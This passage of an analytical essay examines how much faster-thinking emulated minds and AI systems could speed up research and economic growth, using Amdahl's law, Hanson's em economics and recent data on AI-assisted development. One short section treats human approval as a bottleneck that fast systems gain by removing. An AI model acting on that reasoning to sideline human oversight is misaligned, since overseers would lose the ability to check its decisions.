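where L is the size of the machine, v is the speed of signals inside it and K measures how sluggish its moving parts are. (In print, he divides this by the processor's frequency to count the delay in cycles, where he must mean to multiply.) Doubling the size doubles the delay. A robot arm that responds in a fifth of a second keeps a kilo-em waiting for more than three minutes. A supertanker that needs 15 minutes to stop would take ten subjective days, and Hanson thinks a slow mind could steer it perfectly well.

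Animals face a mild version of these problems. Physics Today's *Different animal species perceive time differently* (2013) describes flashing-light experiments in which small birds and certain insects had the fastest vision. A signal takes less time to travel from an orbiting satellite to Earth than from an elephant's spinal cord to its lower leg, according to *Not so fast* (2018), a university announcement about reflex research reprinted by Save the Elephants. Donelan, one of the researchers, suspects that large animals compensate by predicting the consequences of their movements. Small ones may rely on bodies that can absorb a stumble before the nervous system responds. A kilo-em running a crane would likewise have to plan each movement well ahead because it could not correct a mistake quickly, though it would have plenty of time to plan.

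### A conversation with a human

Suppose a human engineer asks a kilo-em a 25-word question, and the kilo-em thinks for an hour and gives a 75-word answer. Both speak at 150 words a minute. The kilo-em records its answer at its own speed, and a computer plays it back slowly enough for the engineer to follow.

| Step | Calendar time | Time for the kilo-em |
|---|---|---|
| The engineer asks the question | 10 seconds | 2 hours 47 minutes |
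| The kilo-em thinks | 3.6 seconds | 1 hour |
| The kilo-em records its answer | 0.03 seconds | 30 seconds |
| The engineer listens | 30 seconds | 8 hours 20 minutes |
| The engineer thinks of the next question | 5 seconds | 1 hour 23 minutes |
| *Whole exchange* | *49 seconds* | *13 hours 31 minutes* |

The engineer gets a carefully considered answer in less than four seconds. By its own clock, the kilo-em spends about an hour on the conversation and more than twelve hours waiting. It can't listen to the question as it is spoken, because speech slowed down a thousandfold is too low to hear, so it has to wait for the recording and play it back faster. A ten-minute meeting would last a week for the kilo-em.

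A fast mind talking with a slower one could do other work between remarks, as people do when they exchange letters, but it would have to remind itself each time what the conversation was about. This would suit a short factual question better than a delicate negotiation.

It could also slow down to k = 1 for the meeting. The ten minutes would then feel like ten minutes, but its fast colleagues would live through a week before it returned. If it stayed on its usual hardware, 99.9% of that machine's capacity would be idle unless someone else could use it. Moving to a slower machine would avoid this waste, but the move would take time. The brain state in the LessWrong estimate was about 2 petabytes, which would take over four hours to send through a single link of one terabit per second. Its colleagues would experience that as half a year. Thousands of links in parallel could cut the transfer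 to seconds.

A third option is to send a slow copy. A copy that attends the meeting for ten minutes at k = 1 needs only as much computing as the original uses in 0.6 seconds, plus memory for a second brain. Hanson calls copies made for short tasks "spurs" and expects them to do most em work. He assumes that early ems could not merge two minds that had diverged, so the copy would have to write a report for the original. The original would then know what the engineer said but would not remember the meeting. After reporting, the copy would end or retire.

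In a blog post, *Fast Em Bosses*, Hanson suggests that when two ems of different speeds want to talk, the slower one could temporarily move to faster hardware. Humans can't do this, so Hanson expects ems that often talk to humans to run at close to human speed.

### Why speeds might cluster

If ems prefer to match the speed of the people they talk to most, they will tend to gather at a few common speeds. This is like choosing a language, where sharing one with friends and colleagues matters more than which one it is. Hanson used speeds 16 times apart in his 2012 talk and settled on a factor of about eight in *The Age of Em*. The table starts at human speed and uses the factor of eight.

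| Speed-up factor | Meeting distance | Height of a matching body | Wait for a reply from the far side of the Earth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15,000 km | 1.7 m | 0.2 seconds |
| 8 | 1,900 km | 21 cm | 1.6 seconds |
| 64 | 230 km | 2.7 cm | 13 seconds |
| 512 | 29 km | 3.3 mm | 1.7 minutes |
| 4,096 | 3.7 km | 0.4 mm | 14 minutes |
| 32,768 | 460 m | 0.05 mm | 1.8 hours |

Ems one step apart could barely hold a conversation, since a ten-second question would last 80 seconds for the faster one. For an em two steps faster, it would last nearly eleven minutes. Hanson expects these groups to become social classes with different cultures, with the faster ems enjoying higher status. Cities might also divide into districts by speed. Faster ems would pay for central locations to be close to the people they talk to. However, he expects the very fastest to live mostly on the outskirts.

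If ems want to talk to each other, it follows fairly directly that their speeds would cluster, but the factor of eight is much less certain. Fewer speeds would give each em more people to talk to, but would also force more ems to run faster or slower than their jobs require. Finding the best balance would require knowing what the jobs are and how much it costs to change speed.

*Fast Em Bosses* gives several reasons for ems to run at different speeds, including the demands of their jobs. Ems that control machinery should react about as quickly as the machinery moves. Teams racing against competitors would run fast, and so would negotiators, who could gain by out-thinking the other side. Ems might also speed up for sleep and leisure, so that a worker could take a subjective day off and return to work two minutes later.

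Managers have a special reason to be fast. In a company with 256 workers, where every four workers share a boss and every four bosses share a boss above them, there are 64 front-line managers and 21 managers above them. Hanson would replace those 21 with a single em running 21 times faster, which would eliminate the meetings among them. Front-line managers would speed up for meetings with this boss.

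### Whether everyone would run fast

In a LessWrong discussion of one of Hanson's talks, *Video Robin Hanson Uploads Economics 101*, readers asked why the rest of the company should be slow. One participant proposed a company of 16 workers, four front-line managers and one chief executive, all running 16 times faster. They would do the same work in the same time as a larger, slower staff but need far less memory, because there would be fewer brains to store. The participant asked why ems wouldn't run fast by default and slow down only when they had to talk to someone far away.

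Hardware costs support this objection. Up to the top cheap speed, a faster em costs slightly less per hour of work, so running slowly saves money only if the em has less work to do.

A reply apparently by Hanson makes three points. An em needs to talk to particular people to get a job done, so having millions of other ems nearby may not help. Hardware would probably be specialised for particular speeds, although ems could move between machines. And most tasks are due at a particular time, with little reward for finishing much sooner.

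The first point, about distance, is the strongest. At k = 1,000,000, an em can talk naturally only to ems within 15 metres. Even if cooling pipes filled half of that space, it could hold about a million computers 19 centimetres across, the largest size that the speed of light allows for an em at that speed. The em would have many others to talk to, but it couldn't talk naturally with a supplier or customer on the next street. The point about timing is weaker, because an em that finished early could pause or start another job. But an em that takes over 16 jobs has to be good at all of them. Another participant gave the example of translating a book into 256 languages when each worker knows only one.

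The objection is strongest for teams that share an office and a set of skills, where Hanson's slow workers look wasteful. It is weaker against his guess that a typical em would run about a thousand times faster than a human. A kilo-em's meeting distance is about the size of a large city, so ems running much faster would lose easy contact with part of the city.

### Why fast minds would prefer each other's company

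Sandberg observes that the slowest participant in an interaction sets its speed. This gives fast systems a reason to deal mostly with one another and limit their contact with humans. He sees milder examples today when organisations sideline people who respond slowly, and when engineers design programs to make as few requests as possible to slow parts of a system.

Suppose a group of kilo-ems, which run a thousand times faster than humans, makes a decision in a hundred steps that each take one subjective minute. A human then spends one minute approving it. The kilo-ems finish their part in six seconds, so the decision takes 66 seconds in total. Making the kilo-ems ten times faster would save only about five seconds, whereas removing the human approval would make the decision eleven times faster.

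## How much history fits into a calendar year

Besides human approval, fast minds would have to wait for slow steps in research, such as growing cells, building machines and testing drugs. How much progress they could make in a year depends on how much of their work consists of such steps.

A summary of *Holden Karnofsky on the most important century*, an interview published by Wiblin and Harris (2021), describes reaching in a few years what would normally take tens of thousands. In the interview, Karnofsky says that many people would find a stable digital civilisation spread across the galaxy plausible if humanity had 100,000 years to develop the technology. He argues that it could come much sooner if machines could copy or automate whatever humans do to move the economy forward.

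A community of ems at k = 1,000 would live through a thousand subjective years in one calendar year, but not necessarily make a thousand years' worth of progress. For example, if astronomers at that speed spent the calendar year waiting for engineers to finish a telescope, they would go a thousand subjective years without new observations.

The best reason to expect a lot from speed is that discoveries depend on earlier discoveries. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, the AI theorist Yudkowsky (2013) argues that the twenty-first century differs from the eleventh mainly because there has been time for events to happen one after another. Nobody could have invented the jet plane at the same time as the internal combustion engine, or the transistor before someone had discovered electricity.

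Computers can fit very long sequences of steps into a short time. If humans had talked without pausing for 150,000 years, making one statement every five seconds, they would have made about a trillion statements. An ordinary processor from 2013 could carry out about a hundred trillion sequential operations in a day, though each operation is much simpler than a statement, as Yudkowsky acknowledges. A discovery may also need a step that no processor can perform, and by Amdahl's law, the time such steps take limits how much faster processors can speed up the whole process.

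### Amdahl's law

Suppose a task takes one year, and a share p of that year goes on thought that a fast mind could speed up by a factor of k. The thinking then takes p/k years, while everything else still takes 1 − p years. The whole task becomes faster by a factor of

S = 1/((1 − p) + p/k)

| Share of time spent on thought (p) | Speed-up of the task at k = 10 | at k = 1,000 | at k = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
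| 50% | 1.8 | 2 | 2 |
| 90% | 5.3 | 10 | 10 |
| 99% | 9.2 | 91 | 100 |
| 99.9% | 9.9 | 500 | 999 |

The overall speedup S can never exceed 1/(1 − p), where p is the share of the work that speeds up with the mind. If a tenth of the work has to happen at its old pace, a kilo-em, which runs a thousand times faster than a human, gets almost the full tenfold gain. An em running a million times faster than a human gets practically nothing more.

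A century of progress in one year means S = 100. At k = 1,000, this requires p to be about 99.1%, so less than eleven months of the hundred years of work could be anything other than thought. Raising k to a million lowers the required p only to 99.0%. Three centuries in six months would require a p of 99.93% at k = 1,000, which leaves about ten weeks for all the experiments, construction and waiting in 300 years of work.

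Few fields come close to these shares. The next table applies the formula at k = 1,000 to four invented projects, whose durations are only meant to be plausible.

| Project | Time at human speed | Steps that keep their old pace | Time for kilo-ems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proving a theorem | 3 years | 1 day to run a computer check | 2 days |
| Adding a large feature to a program | 6 months | 5 weeks of automated tests and trials with users | 5 weeks |
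| Designing a chip | 3 years | 9 months to make and test prototypes | 9 months |
| Testing a drug | 6 years | 5 years to follow the patients | 5 years |

Ordinary computer programs are among the slow steps. Running an em faster does not speed up the software it uses, so a kilo-em that starts a one-minute test waits almost 17 subjective hours for the result. Chip designers depend heavily on simulations that run overnight, so even nine months may be too short an estimate for them.

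The formula also assumes that thinking and waiting never overlap and that the project stays the same. But a fast team could work on something else during an experiment, reorganise its work to need fewer slow steps, or choose problems that need none. A civilisation of kilo-ems might therefore advance much faster than ours in mathematics but only a little faster in medicine.

### A room where time runs 365 times faster

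Branwen's *The Hyperbolic Time Chamber & Brain Emulation* uses a room from the Japanese cartoon *Dragon Ball Z* to consider the value of speed. The room's door opens once a day, and during that day the people inside live through a year. Branwen ignores the cartoon's limit of two people and asks what anyone would do with such a room in the real world.

The room does not extend its occupants' lives. Someone who spends a year inside comes out a year older and will die a year earlier by the calendar. An athlete injured just before the Olympics might accept that trade, but most people would not. A person could leave after a few weeks of calendar time with a dozen doctorates, but would have spent some of the best years of their life effectively in prison. Nobody can leave early, send a message or receive supplies. The occupants have to bring a year's food, and if they fall ill, only the people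 who came in with them can treat them.

Research would suffer too. If a laptop breaks or a project needs one more chemical, the researcher may have to wait most of a year. Questions that people in the outside world could settle by email have to wait too. Scientists also rely on other people to find their mistakes and tell them what has already been discovered. A small, isolated group could easily spend months on an idea that an outsider would have told it to drop.

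Branwen finds some uses for the room, mostly in races where being first is worth a lot of money. A hedge fund could send in its analysts with a copy of all the data they need. Google could send in its Android programmers, who might return the next day with a year's worth of improvements. But other people would still have to test and review the new code in the real world and get it to customers. By Amdahl's law, these steps limit the overall gain because the room speeds up only the programmers' part of the job.

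A room where a year passes during one day outside would be less useful for computing than one might expect. A company could run 365 cheap servers outside for a day instead of one expensive server in the room for a year, provided it can divide the work. Some calculations are hard to divide, including some that search for the best way to allocate resources. But programs can often find good approximate answers to these quickly, and Branwen could not think of a case where a slightly better answer would clearly justify the cost.

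He compares the time chamber to modafinil, a drug that lets people skip a night's sleep and gain eight hours, but which has not revolutionised the world. He expects that a world with time chambers would look much like ours, with occasional bursts of progress when a group came out of one.

Branwen thinks an em running at k = 365 would escape most of the room's disadvantages. It could use the internet. A page that loads in one second would take about six minutes of the em's time, which is annoying but much better than waiting up to a year. While it waited, it could switch to another task or, if it had nothing to do, slow down to human speed.

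Living fast would also have fewer drawbacks for an em than for a person in the sealed room. Power stations and chip factories outside would keep supplying it, so it would not need to bring a year's provisions. That outside supply would also let far more minds run fast than could live in a sealed room. An em would not age, so it could study for a dozen doctorates without giving up its best years. Programmers might also improve it in ways that are impossible for humans. Branwen suspects that people who dismiss the value of fast minds are in effect imagining them locked in the room.

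Branwen is right about isolation, but the room has one large advantage over a computer because everything inside it speeds up, including wine, cheese and laboratory animals. He suggests using it for experiments on ageing in primates, and a five-year study of monkeys would take five days of outside time. An em at k = 365 speeds up only its own thinking, so it would wait the full five years for the same study, which is more than 1,800 years by its own clock.

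### Slow experiments

In *Thinkism*, the technology writer Kevin Kelly objects to predictions of sudden progress mainly because experiments are slow. He quotes a scenario in which a new AI works out within hours how to design artificial proteins, orders them online from laboratories and receives them by courier two days later. The proteins then assemble themselves into a device that can build more advanced technology. Kelly says such stories rest on "thinkism", the belief that enough intelligence can solve a problem without further work.

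Kelly's main example is ageing. He argues that nobody could discover how cells age just by reading the existing literature, because much of the necessary data has yet to be collected from living cells, which take days, months or years to respond. Physicists, however clever, likewise could not have learned what happens to subatomic particles without building a collider. Kelly answers "not much" when asked what would happen the day after a superhuman AI appeared.

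Kelly expects such an AI to speed up science significantly. He objects to the idea of instant results, so his argument does not rule out progress at ten times the normal rate. It could rule out a hundredfold rate, depending on how much of science consists of waiting.

According to Yudkowsky, faster thinking would speed up some fields much more than others. Mathematicians are limited almost entirely by how fast they think, whereas astronomers who thought twice as fast would still be limited mostly by their share of telescope time. He points out that astronomers and particle physicists schedule every minute on their instruments, while most laboratories close at night. From this he infers that researchers in science generally are short of thinking time rather than equipment time.

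The inference works better for equipment than for living things. A microscope that sits idle overnight is clearly not the laboratory's bottleneck. Cell cultures, however, keep growing after everyone has gone home, so a biologist who could think all night might still have to wait for them.

Yudkowsky also argues that fast researchers would change what laboratories invest in. Laboratories have little reason to build a faster instrument while a slow human has to interpret its output. Once thinking is fast, the instrument becomes the main obstacle and is far more valuable to improve. He accepts that better instruments may not arrive quickly, since building equipment takes much longer than rewriting a program.

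Running more experiments at once can save time, depending on what the experimenters are waiting for. Suppose a heart drug trial needs to record 500 heart attacks, and 2% of the patients have one each year. The trial takes about five years with 5,000 patients and about one year with 25,000. But if the researchers want to know whether the drug damages the liver after five years of use, they have to wait at least five years, however many patients they enroll. Extra patients also require more clinics and money, which fast thinking does not directly supply.

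Choosing experiments better could save even more time. Suppose there are 1,024 possible explanations for a disease, and each experiment takes six months. Testing them one at a time would take about 256 years on average. If each experiment could rule out half of the remaining explanations, researchers would need only ten experiments, or five years. A mind with centuries to think between experiments would presumably find better designs than a human team under pressure to publish. It might also find answers in old data that nobody had time to analyse properly. But the ten experiments would still take five years if each design depended on the previous result.

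Simulation is the most ambitious reply. A reader commenting on Kelly's essay notes that economists, biologists and astrophysicists already use detailed computer models of what they study. Experimenting on such a model is a form of thinking, so it can go as fast as the hardware allows. Kelly anticipated this. He expects people to simulate cells one day, but says they will have to check the simulations against real cells, which can go no faster than the cells themselves. Each new model needs this check, but researchers can then use the model many times.

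Protein folding has since provided a partial test. Yudkowsky wrote that if anyone could predict the shapes of proteins by thought alone, molecular nanotechnology would probably follow very soon. In 2020, the AI program AlphaFold 2 predicted many protein shapes about as accurately as laboratory methods could measure them. It replaced months of laboratory work with a short calculation, but it had learned from well over 100,000 structures that experimenters had spent decades collecting. Molecular nanotechnology has not followed, which is evidence against a quick path from predicting protein shapes to building it, although Yudkowsky was imagining that a superintelligence would do the rest of the work.

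Experiments on digital people would be much faster, because their subjects could run at any speed. Karnofsky gives the example of someone who wonders whether to take up meditation and makes a copy that tries it for several years. Since the copy and the original start out identical, comparing them would reveal more than comparing two groups of strangers. At k = 1,000, a five-year trial would take less than two days. Social science might therefore advance much faster than medicine in a world of ems. Its findings would apply to biological humans only if the ems responded as biological humans do.

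### One fast mind or a thousand slow ones

The table compares one em at k = 1,000 with a thousand ems at k = 1 on tasks that would take one person 100 days.

| Task | One em at k = 1,000 | 1,000 ems at k = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| A proof where each step depends on the last | 2.4 hours | 100 days |
| 1,000 unrelated calculations | 2.4 hours | 2.4 hours |
| A design problem of which half can be divided | 2.4 hours | 50 days |
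| The same kind of problem with a 10-day laboratory test | 10 days | 55 days |

The laboratory test reduces the fast em's lead on the design problem from a factor of 500 to about five. With a longer test, the lead would almost disappear.

Programmers say that nine women cannot have a baby in one month, meaning that adding people does not always make work go faster. Yudkowsky thinks chip companies behave as if they agree. He argues that Intel could have afforded to hire twice as many researchers to produce new generations of chips twice as fast, but did not. He infers that Intel expected its most valuable discoveries to build on ones it had not yet made. Carl Shulman, commenting on a draft, suggested that Intel may instead have been waiting for discoveries by people outside the company.

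A kilo-em could replace a thousand slow workers by giving each job a little time in turn. While it waited for one human to finish speaking, for example, it could talk to many others.

Besides being more varied, the slow ems would take longer to become repetitive. Vinge thought that a mind whose capacity did not grow would resemble a repeating tape loop after a few thousand years. A kilo-em would reach that age in a few calendar years. Its owners could restart it from an older copy, but it would lose everything it had learned since that copy was made.

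Speed also does little for a mind, such as Vinge's fast-thinking dog, that cannot understand the problem. In *Genius dogs*, Bostrom (1997) asked whether a human brain or a dog's brain would become superintelligent if sped up enough. He noted that any ordinary person with enough scrap paper could act as a universal Turing machine, a machine that can carry out any computation. In principle, then, a fast enough person could work through the program of a far more intelligent mind by hand.

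Yudkowsky doubts that this would count as understanding, because someone who cannot learn linear algebra could simulate the mathematician John von Neumann on paper forever and still not understand the subject. The understanding would be on the paper. The method would also be impractical. The brain model in the LessWrong estimate needs 1.4 × 10¹⁹ operations for each simulated second, so an em at k = 1,000,000 that did one operation per subjective second would need about 440,000 calendar years to simulate one second of thought. With Carlsmith's much lower estimate of 10¹⁵ operations, it would still need more than 30 years.

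Yudkowsky expects the largest gains for an AI to come from better algorithms. When he was younger, he asked what would happen once computers that kept doubling in speed were doing the research. By 2013, he no longer thought faster hardware was likely to be a major factor in rapid self-improvement.

### Forecasts of a century in a decade

Recent forecasts tend to be about AI, and several put the speed-up closer to tenfold than a thousandfold. In his essay *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, thought powerful AI could bring 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine within 5 to 10 years, which he called a "compressed 21st century". He imagined millions of copies of an AI smarter than most Nobel Prize winners, working at 10 to 100 times human speed, but expected laboratory work, missing data and clinical trials to slow them down.

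Even this forecast is demanding under Amdahl's law. At k = 100, a tenfold speed-up requires thought to make up about 91% of the time that progress in biology now takes. At k = 10, it requires 100%. But Amodei also expects the AIs to invent better ways of measuring and controlling living things, so that each experiment would achieve more.

William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), argue that AI could produce a century of technological progress in a decade. Their main reason is that more chips and more efficient software could increase total AI research effort quickly, while the number of human researchers grows slowly. They also consider factors that could slow progress, including diminishing returns to research and the need for physical experiments. Much of their argument would hold even if AI copies ran only at human speed, as Karnofsky's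 would.

*AI 2027* (2025), a scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo and several co-authors, is bolder but concerns a narrower field. It describes a fictional company whose AI systems take over AI research. At one stage, it has the equivalent of 50,000 copies of the best human programmer working at 30 times human speed, but research on algorithms moves only about four times faster. Later, it runs 300,000 copies of a better system at about 50 times human speed, and research speeds up by about 50 times. The main bottleneck is computing power for experiments.

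The later stage is harder to justify than the earlier one. If AIs only thought faster, a fiftyfold speed-up at k = 50 would leave no time for experiments that still ran at their old pace. The scenario therefore depends on AIs that are also better at research than any human and so need fewer experiments for each discovery. AI research is unusually well suited to this because its experiments run on computers and can often be made smaller, whereas a biology experiment that needs a year cannot be shortened by scaling it down.

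### What AI has sped up so far

Software offers the best evidence on whether faster work leads to faster results, because programmers leave detailed records. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. They compared developers who had started using AI tools with similar developers from the same week a year earlier. The tools ranged from autocomplete to agents that work without supervision.

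| Measure of output | Change for developers using all the AI tools |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times as many |
| Files changed | 3.9 times |
| Saved sets of changes ("commits") | 2.8 times |
| Changes submitted for review | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Software releases | 1.3 times |

The gains shrink at each stage from writing code to releasing a product. Demirer and colleagues attribute this to the work humans still do, such as reviewing changes and preparing releases. In September 2026, Eastwood's *AI boosts worker productivity* reported an observation from the team that developers can apparently do in minutes what used to take a day. The number of finished programs has not risen in proportion.

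To describe the bottleneck, Demirer and colleagues estimated an elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input can replace another. They found a value of 0.25 between what AI produces at one stage and the human effort at the next. A standard formula with that elasticity is

output = (w × a⁻³ + (1 − w) × h⁻³)^(−1/3)

where a is the amount of AI-assisted work, h is the human effort, and w is the weight of the AI-assisted work. Both a and h start at 1. If the two have equal weight, even an unlimited supply of code raises output at the next stage by only 26%. Amdahl's law is the same formula with −1 in place of each −3 and in the final exponent, which corresponds to an elasticity of 0.5. With equal weights, it would allow output to double. The bottleneck in software may be tighter than in Amdahl's law because extra code gives reviewers extra work.

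The study also found that new apps had become more common overall across four large app marketplaces since mid-2025, but people's total use of new apps in the first three months after release had not increased. Writing software faster did not immediately lead to more use, perhaps because the extra apps were poor or because users needed longer to find them.

The developers in the study chose when to adopt the tools, so they may have been about to become more productive anyway, although their activity before adoption looked similar to the comparison group's. The study could not measure code quality directly and left out most software that companies write for their own use. It also measured AI tools that help humans, and some of the bottlenecks it found would loosen if AI could review code reliably.

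In a test associated with Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026), Claude made a piece of code for training a model run 52 times faster. This figure measures the speedup of the code, not how fast Claude worked compared with a person. Training code is also only one part of developing a model, and at that stage Anthropic had found no sustained doubling of its overall rate of progress.

That finding is now out of date. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, examined Anthropic's internal data from August to October 2026 and published a report on 5 November. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, the company's scores on a combined index of benchmarks had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they had before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). At the earlier pace, one year's progress would have taken about two years. METR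 was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause.

Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) adds that METR attributed about 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI, though METR considered that number very uncertain. Allowing for other sources of error, METR thought the true speed-up could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3.

Anthropic's employees reported much larger gains in their own work. In informal polls, users of its most capable internal model estimated on average that they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. METR treated the polls as very weak evidence, because people put little effort into their answers and a faster employee does not speed up the whole company by the same amount. Still, both figures could be right. By Amdahl's law, speeding up about half the work twelvefold would make the whole process 1.9 times as fast. Even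 if that half took no time at all, the process would be only about 2.1 times as fast.

However, the share of work that AI can speed up is not fixed. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* describes an index that Anthropic uses to track it. In August 2026, Claude could complete most of a task from a general instruction, under human supervision, in 26% of Anthropic's measured AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February. Claude was not fully autonomous in any area. About 30,000 agents were working at once on Anthropic's busiest internal platform, so the company was gaining from the number of AIs as well as the speed of each one.

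If AI takes over more of the remaining steps, the overall speed-up could rise quickly. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Zvi Mowshowitz writes that Anthropic's estimate was at least 1.5 about six weeks before METR's report and about 1.7 in a later document. METR's figure was higher because it included newer, unreleased models. Mowshowitz says that progress is several months ahead of the *AI 2027* timeline and that, by a naive extrapolation, AI systems would be developing their successors without human help in less than a year.

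That extrapolation is risky. The index mostly covers tasks whose results are easy to check, so it may exaggerate how much the models have improved. Progress from 2023 to 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would make the recent pace look more impressive. METR saw no evidence of a major bottleneck in the next 12 months, but it had changed its mind about possible bottlenecks several times during the investigation and had little confidence in that conclusion.

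Outsiders cannot easily check any of this, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR considered most useful. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the decision in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He said publishing exactly what drives the speed-up would show other developers how to go faster. He agreed that AI was speeding up Anthropic's research but found it hard to say exactly how much.

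## Economic growth, wages and human property

Karnofsky and Hanson both expect digital people to make the economy grow explosively, but they disagree about how much speed would add to that growth. In *Digital People Would Be An Even Bigger Deal*, Karnofsky argues that copying workers could by itself make the economy double every year or every month, and that running the copies faster would raise growth further. Hanson counts the claim about speed among the myths about growth, writing that the speed of ems "should not much increase growth". He argues that an em economy would grow fast mainly because factories could make workers as quickly as they make other equipment.

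### Why copying matters more than speed

Hanson's argument rests on diminishing returns. Economists often write an economy's output as

output = A × K^α × L^(1 − α)

where K is the stock of machines and buildings, L is the number of hours people work, A is the level of technology and α is about one third. If K doubles and L stays the same, output rises by only 26%, because nobody is free to run the new machines. Factories can turn out machines in weeks, but raising and training a worker takes about twenty years. Growth today therefore has to come mostly from better technology.

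*Brain emulation economies* (2015), a short paper by Hanson, describes a similar shortage in each earlier era. Foragers ran short of food sources, farmers ran short of good land, and industrial economies run short of skilled workers. An em economy would not, because a factory that makes computers is also making workers. K and L could then double together, and output would double with them. In *The Labor-From-Factories Explosion*, a post on his blog Overcoming Bias, Hanson notes that economists call this an AK model. Its growth rate is

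growth rate = s × a − d

where s is the share of output that people reinvest, a is the yearly output from each dollar of capital, and d is the share of capital that wears out each year.

For the economy to double every month under the formula, each dollar of capital would have to produce a dollar's worth of output every five weeks, even if the economy reinvested 80% of its output and nothing ever wore out. The world's buildings and machines now take three years or more to do so. Cheap em labour would let factories run day and night at full capacity, but output per dollar of capital would still have to rise about thirtyfold.

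Neither formula includes speed. L measures hours of work, and a thousand ems at human speed supply as many hours as one kilo-em, using about the same amount of computing. Hanson also thinks most innovation comes from people who build and use things, so how much computers improve would depend on how many are in use.

Karnofsky's case depends on coordination, because managers could speed up the teams that hold up everyone else, which copying alone can't do. How much this adds to growth depends on how much of the total time goes to thinking. Suppose that duplicating a factory takes 30 days of construction and 3 days of planning at human speed. Running the planners at k = 1,000 cuts the total from 33 days to about 30, which raises the growth rate by about 10%. If the planning took 300 days, the same speedup would multiply the growth rate by about eleven.

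Hanson's conclusion therefore follows if construction is the slow part, as he assumes. But an economy that doubles every month has only a month to design, finance and staff a second copy of itself. Managers running at human speed (k = 1) could hardly do that, so fast minds may be necessary for such growth even if they do not cause it.

### Two estimates of the doubling time

Hanson estimates the doubling time partly from how fast factories could reproduce their own mass. In a 2016 review for Econlib, the economist Bryan Caplan quotes the book's example of a 3D printer that can make about half of its own parts in three days. The printer could copy itself in about a week if the other half took as long, or in five weeks if the other half took ten times as long.

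The example is too favourable because printers of this kind make their own plastic parts, but their motors and electronics come from long supply chains. Ems would need computer chips above all, and a new chip factory takes years to build.

A later estimate, in *The Industrial Explosion* (Davidson and Hadshar, 2025), is slower. Once AI could do all the thinking, it would at first direct human workers, and physical output might rise about tenfold within a few years as organisations became better run and manual workers more productive. Robots would then replace the workers. Davidson and Hadshar think these robots and their factories could reproduce themselves about once a year with current physical technology, whereas the world's stock of robots most recently took six years to double. They expect that tiny machines will eventually replicate within days or weeks, but they call their work a rough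 research note.

Hanson bases his other estimate on history. *Economics Of The Singularity*, his 2008 article for the magazine IEEE Spectrum, divides the human past into three eras of fairly steady growth.

| Era | Doubling time | Growth compared with the previous era | Doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hunting and gathering | 250,000 years | – | 9 |
| Farming | 900 years | About 250 times faster | 7 |
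| Industry | 15 years | About 60 times faster | 10 so far |

If growth sped up by a similar factor again, he writes, the world economy would double in between a week and a month, though the article's figures imply a range of about three weeks to three months. For the book, he chose a doubling time of one month. He also expects the change to be sudden. Within three years of the first clear sign, the economy would be doubling annually, and within two more years it might grow a millionfold.

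If the era had about as many doublings as earlier eras, it would end after roughly a year. Hanson says a year or two, and does not claim to know what would follow.

This pattern is based on only two transitions, and the older figures come from guesses about prehistoric populations. It gives some reason not to treat present growth rates as permanent, but it is little help in predicting whether output would double every month or every year. Over two years, monthly doubling would multiply output by about 17 million, while annual doubling would multiply it by four.

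A shortage of energy might end monthly doubling early. The sunlight reaching the Earth carries roughly 9,000 times the power humanity now uses. If energy use doubled along with output, it would match all of that sunlight after about 13 months. To keep doubling monthly for a second year, the economy would have to use far less energy for each unit of output, as Hanson hopes more efficient hardware would allow, or collect energy in space.

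### Growth from the inside

Even an economy that doubles every month might feel slow to ems. A kilo-em experiences a month as about 83 years, so it sees the economy grow by 0.8% a year.

| Speed-up factor | Subjective time per monthly doubling | Growth per subjective year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 month | 409,500% |
| 10 | 10 months | 130% |
| 180 | 15 years | 4.7% |
| 1,000 | 83 years | 0.8% |
| 1,000,000 | 83,000 years | 0.0008% |

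To an em running at 180 times human speed, growth feels as fast as Hanson's figure for the industrial era. To faster ems, the world hardly seems to change. A kilo-em, which runs at 1,000 times human speed, could spend a career of 40 subjective years in one trade before the economy had grown by half, whereas slower ems would often have to change jobs because the work had changed.

The typical em would not become 17 million times richer either. Bill Woolsey, commenting on Caplan's review, asked what ems would be producing so much of. Hanson replied that ems would have a subsistence economy, mostly producing what they need to survive: computers, energy, cooling, buildings and communication. Nearly all the growth would go into making more ems.

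### Caplan's objections

Caplan, Hanson's colleague at George Mason University, called the monthly doubling the book's "single craziest claim". He would be amazed if ems even doubled the present growth rate. He expects hundreds of bottlenecks, including zoning and other regulations and shortages of materials and good locations. And if ems were bad at any crucial task, biological humans would have to do it at their usual pace.

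Hanson answered in *Caplan on Age of Em* that people could have made the same argument before the farming and industrial revolutions. Obstacles probably delayed both, but people eventually overcame them. A city or nation that removed the obstacles to em growth could quickly dominate the world, so somebody would have a strong reason to try.

In a rejoinder for Econlib, Caplan wrote that an economy doubling every month would have to overcome "an accelerating series of bottlenecks", because bigger and faster changes meet more obstacles. He put the chance that ems would cause monthly doubling at one in a million, and called that generous. He predicted that at least 95% of economists who study growth data would agree with him. Hanson replies in his summary of the debate that growth rates have twice jumped more than fiftyfold, each time in less time than the economy had previously taken to double.

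Caplan's point about accelerating bottlenecks is strong. If the supply of some essential input can double only every five years, the economy must find a substitute or slow down. Odds of one in a million are much harder to defend, because someone who applied the same rule in 1700 would also have dismissed industrial growth.

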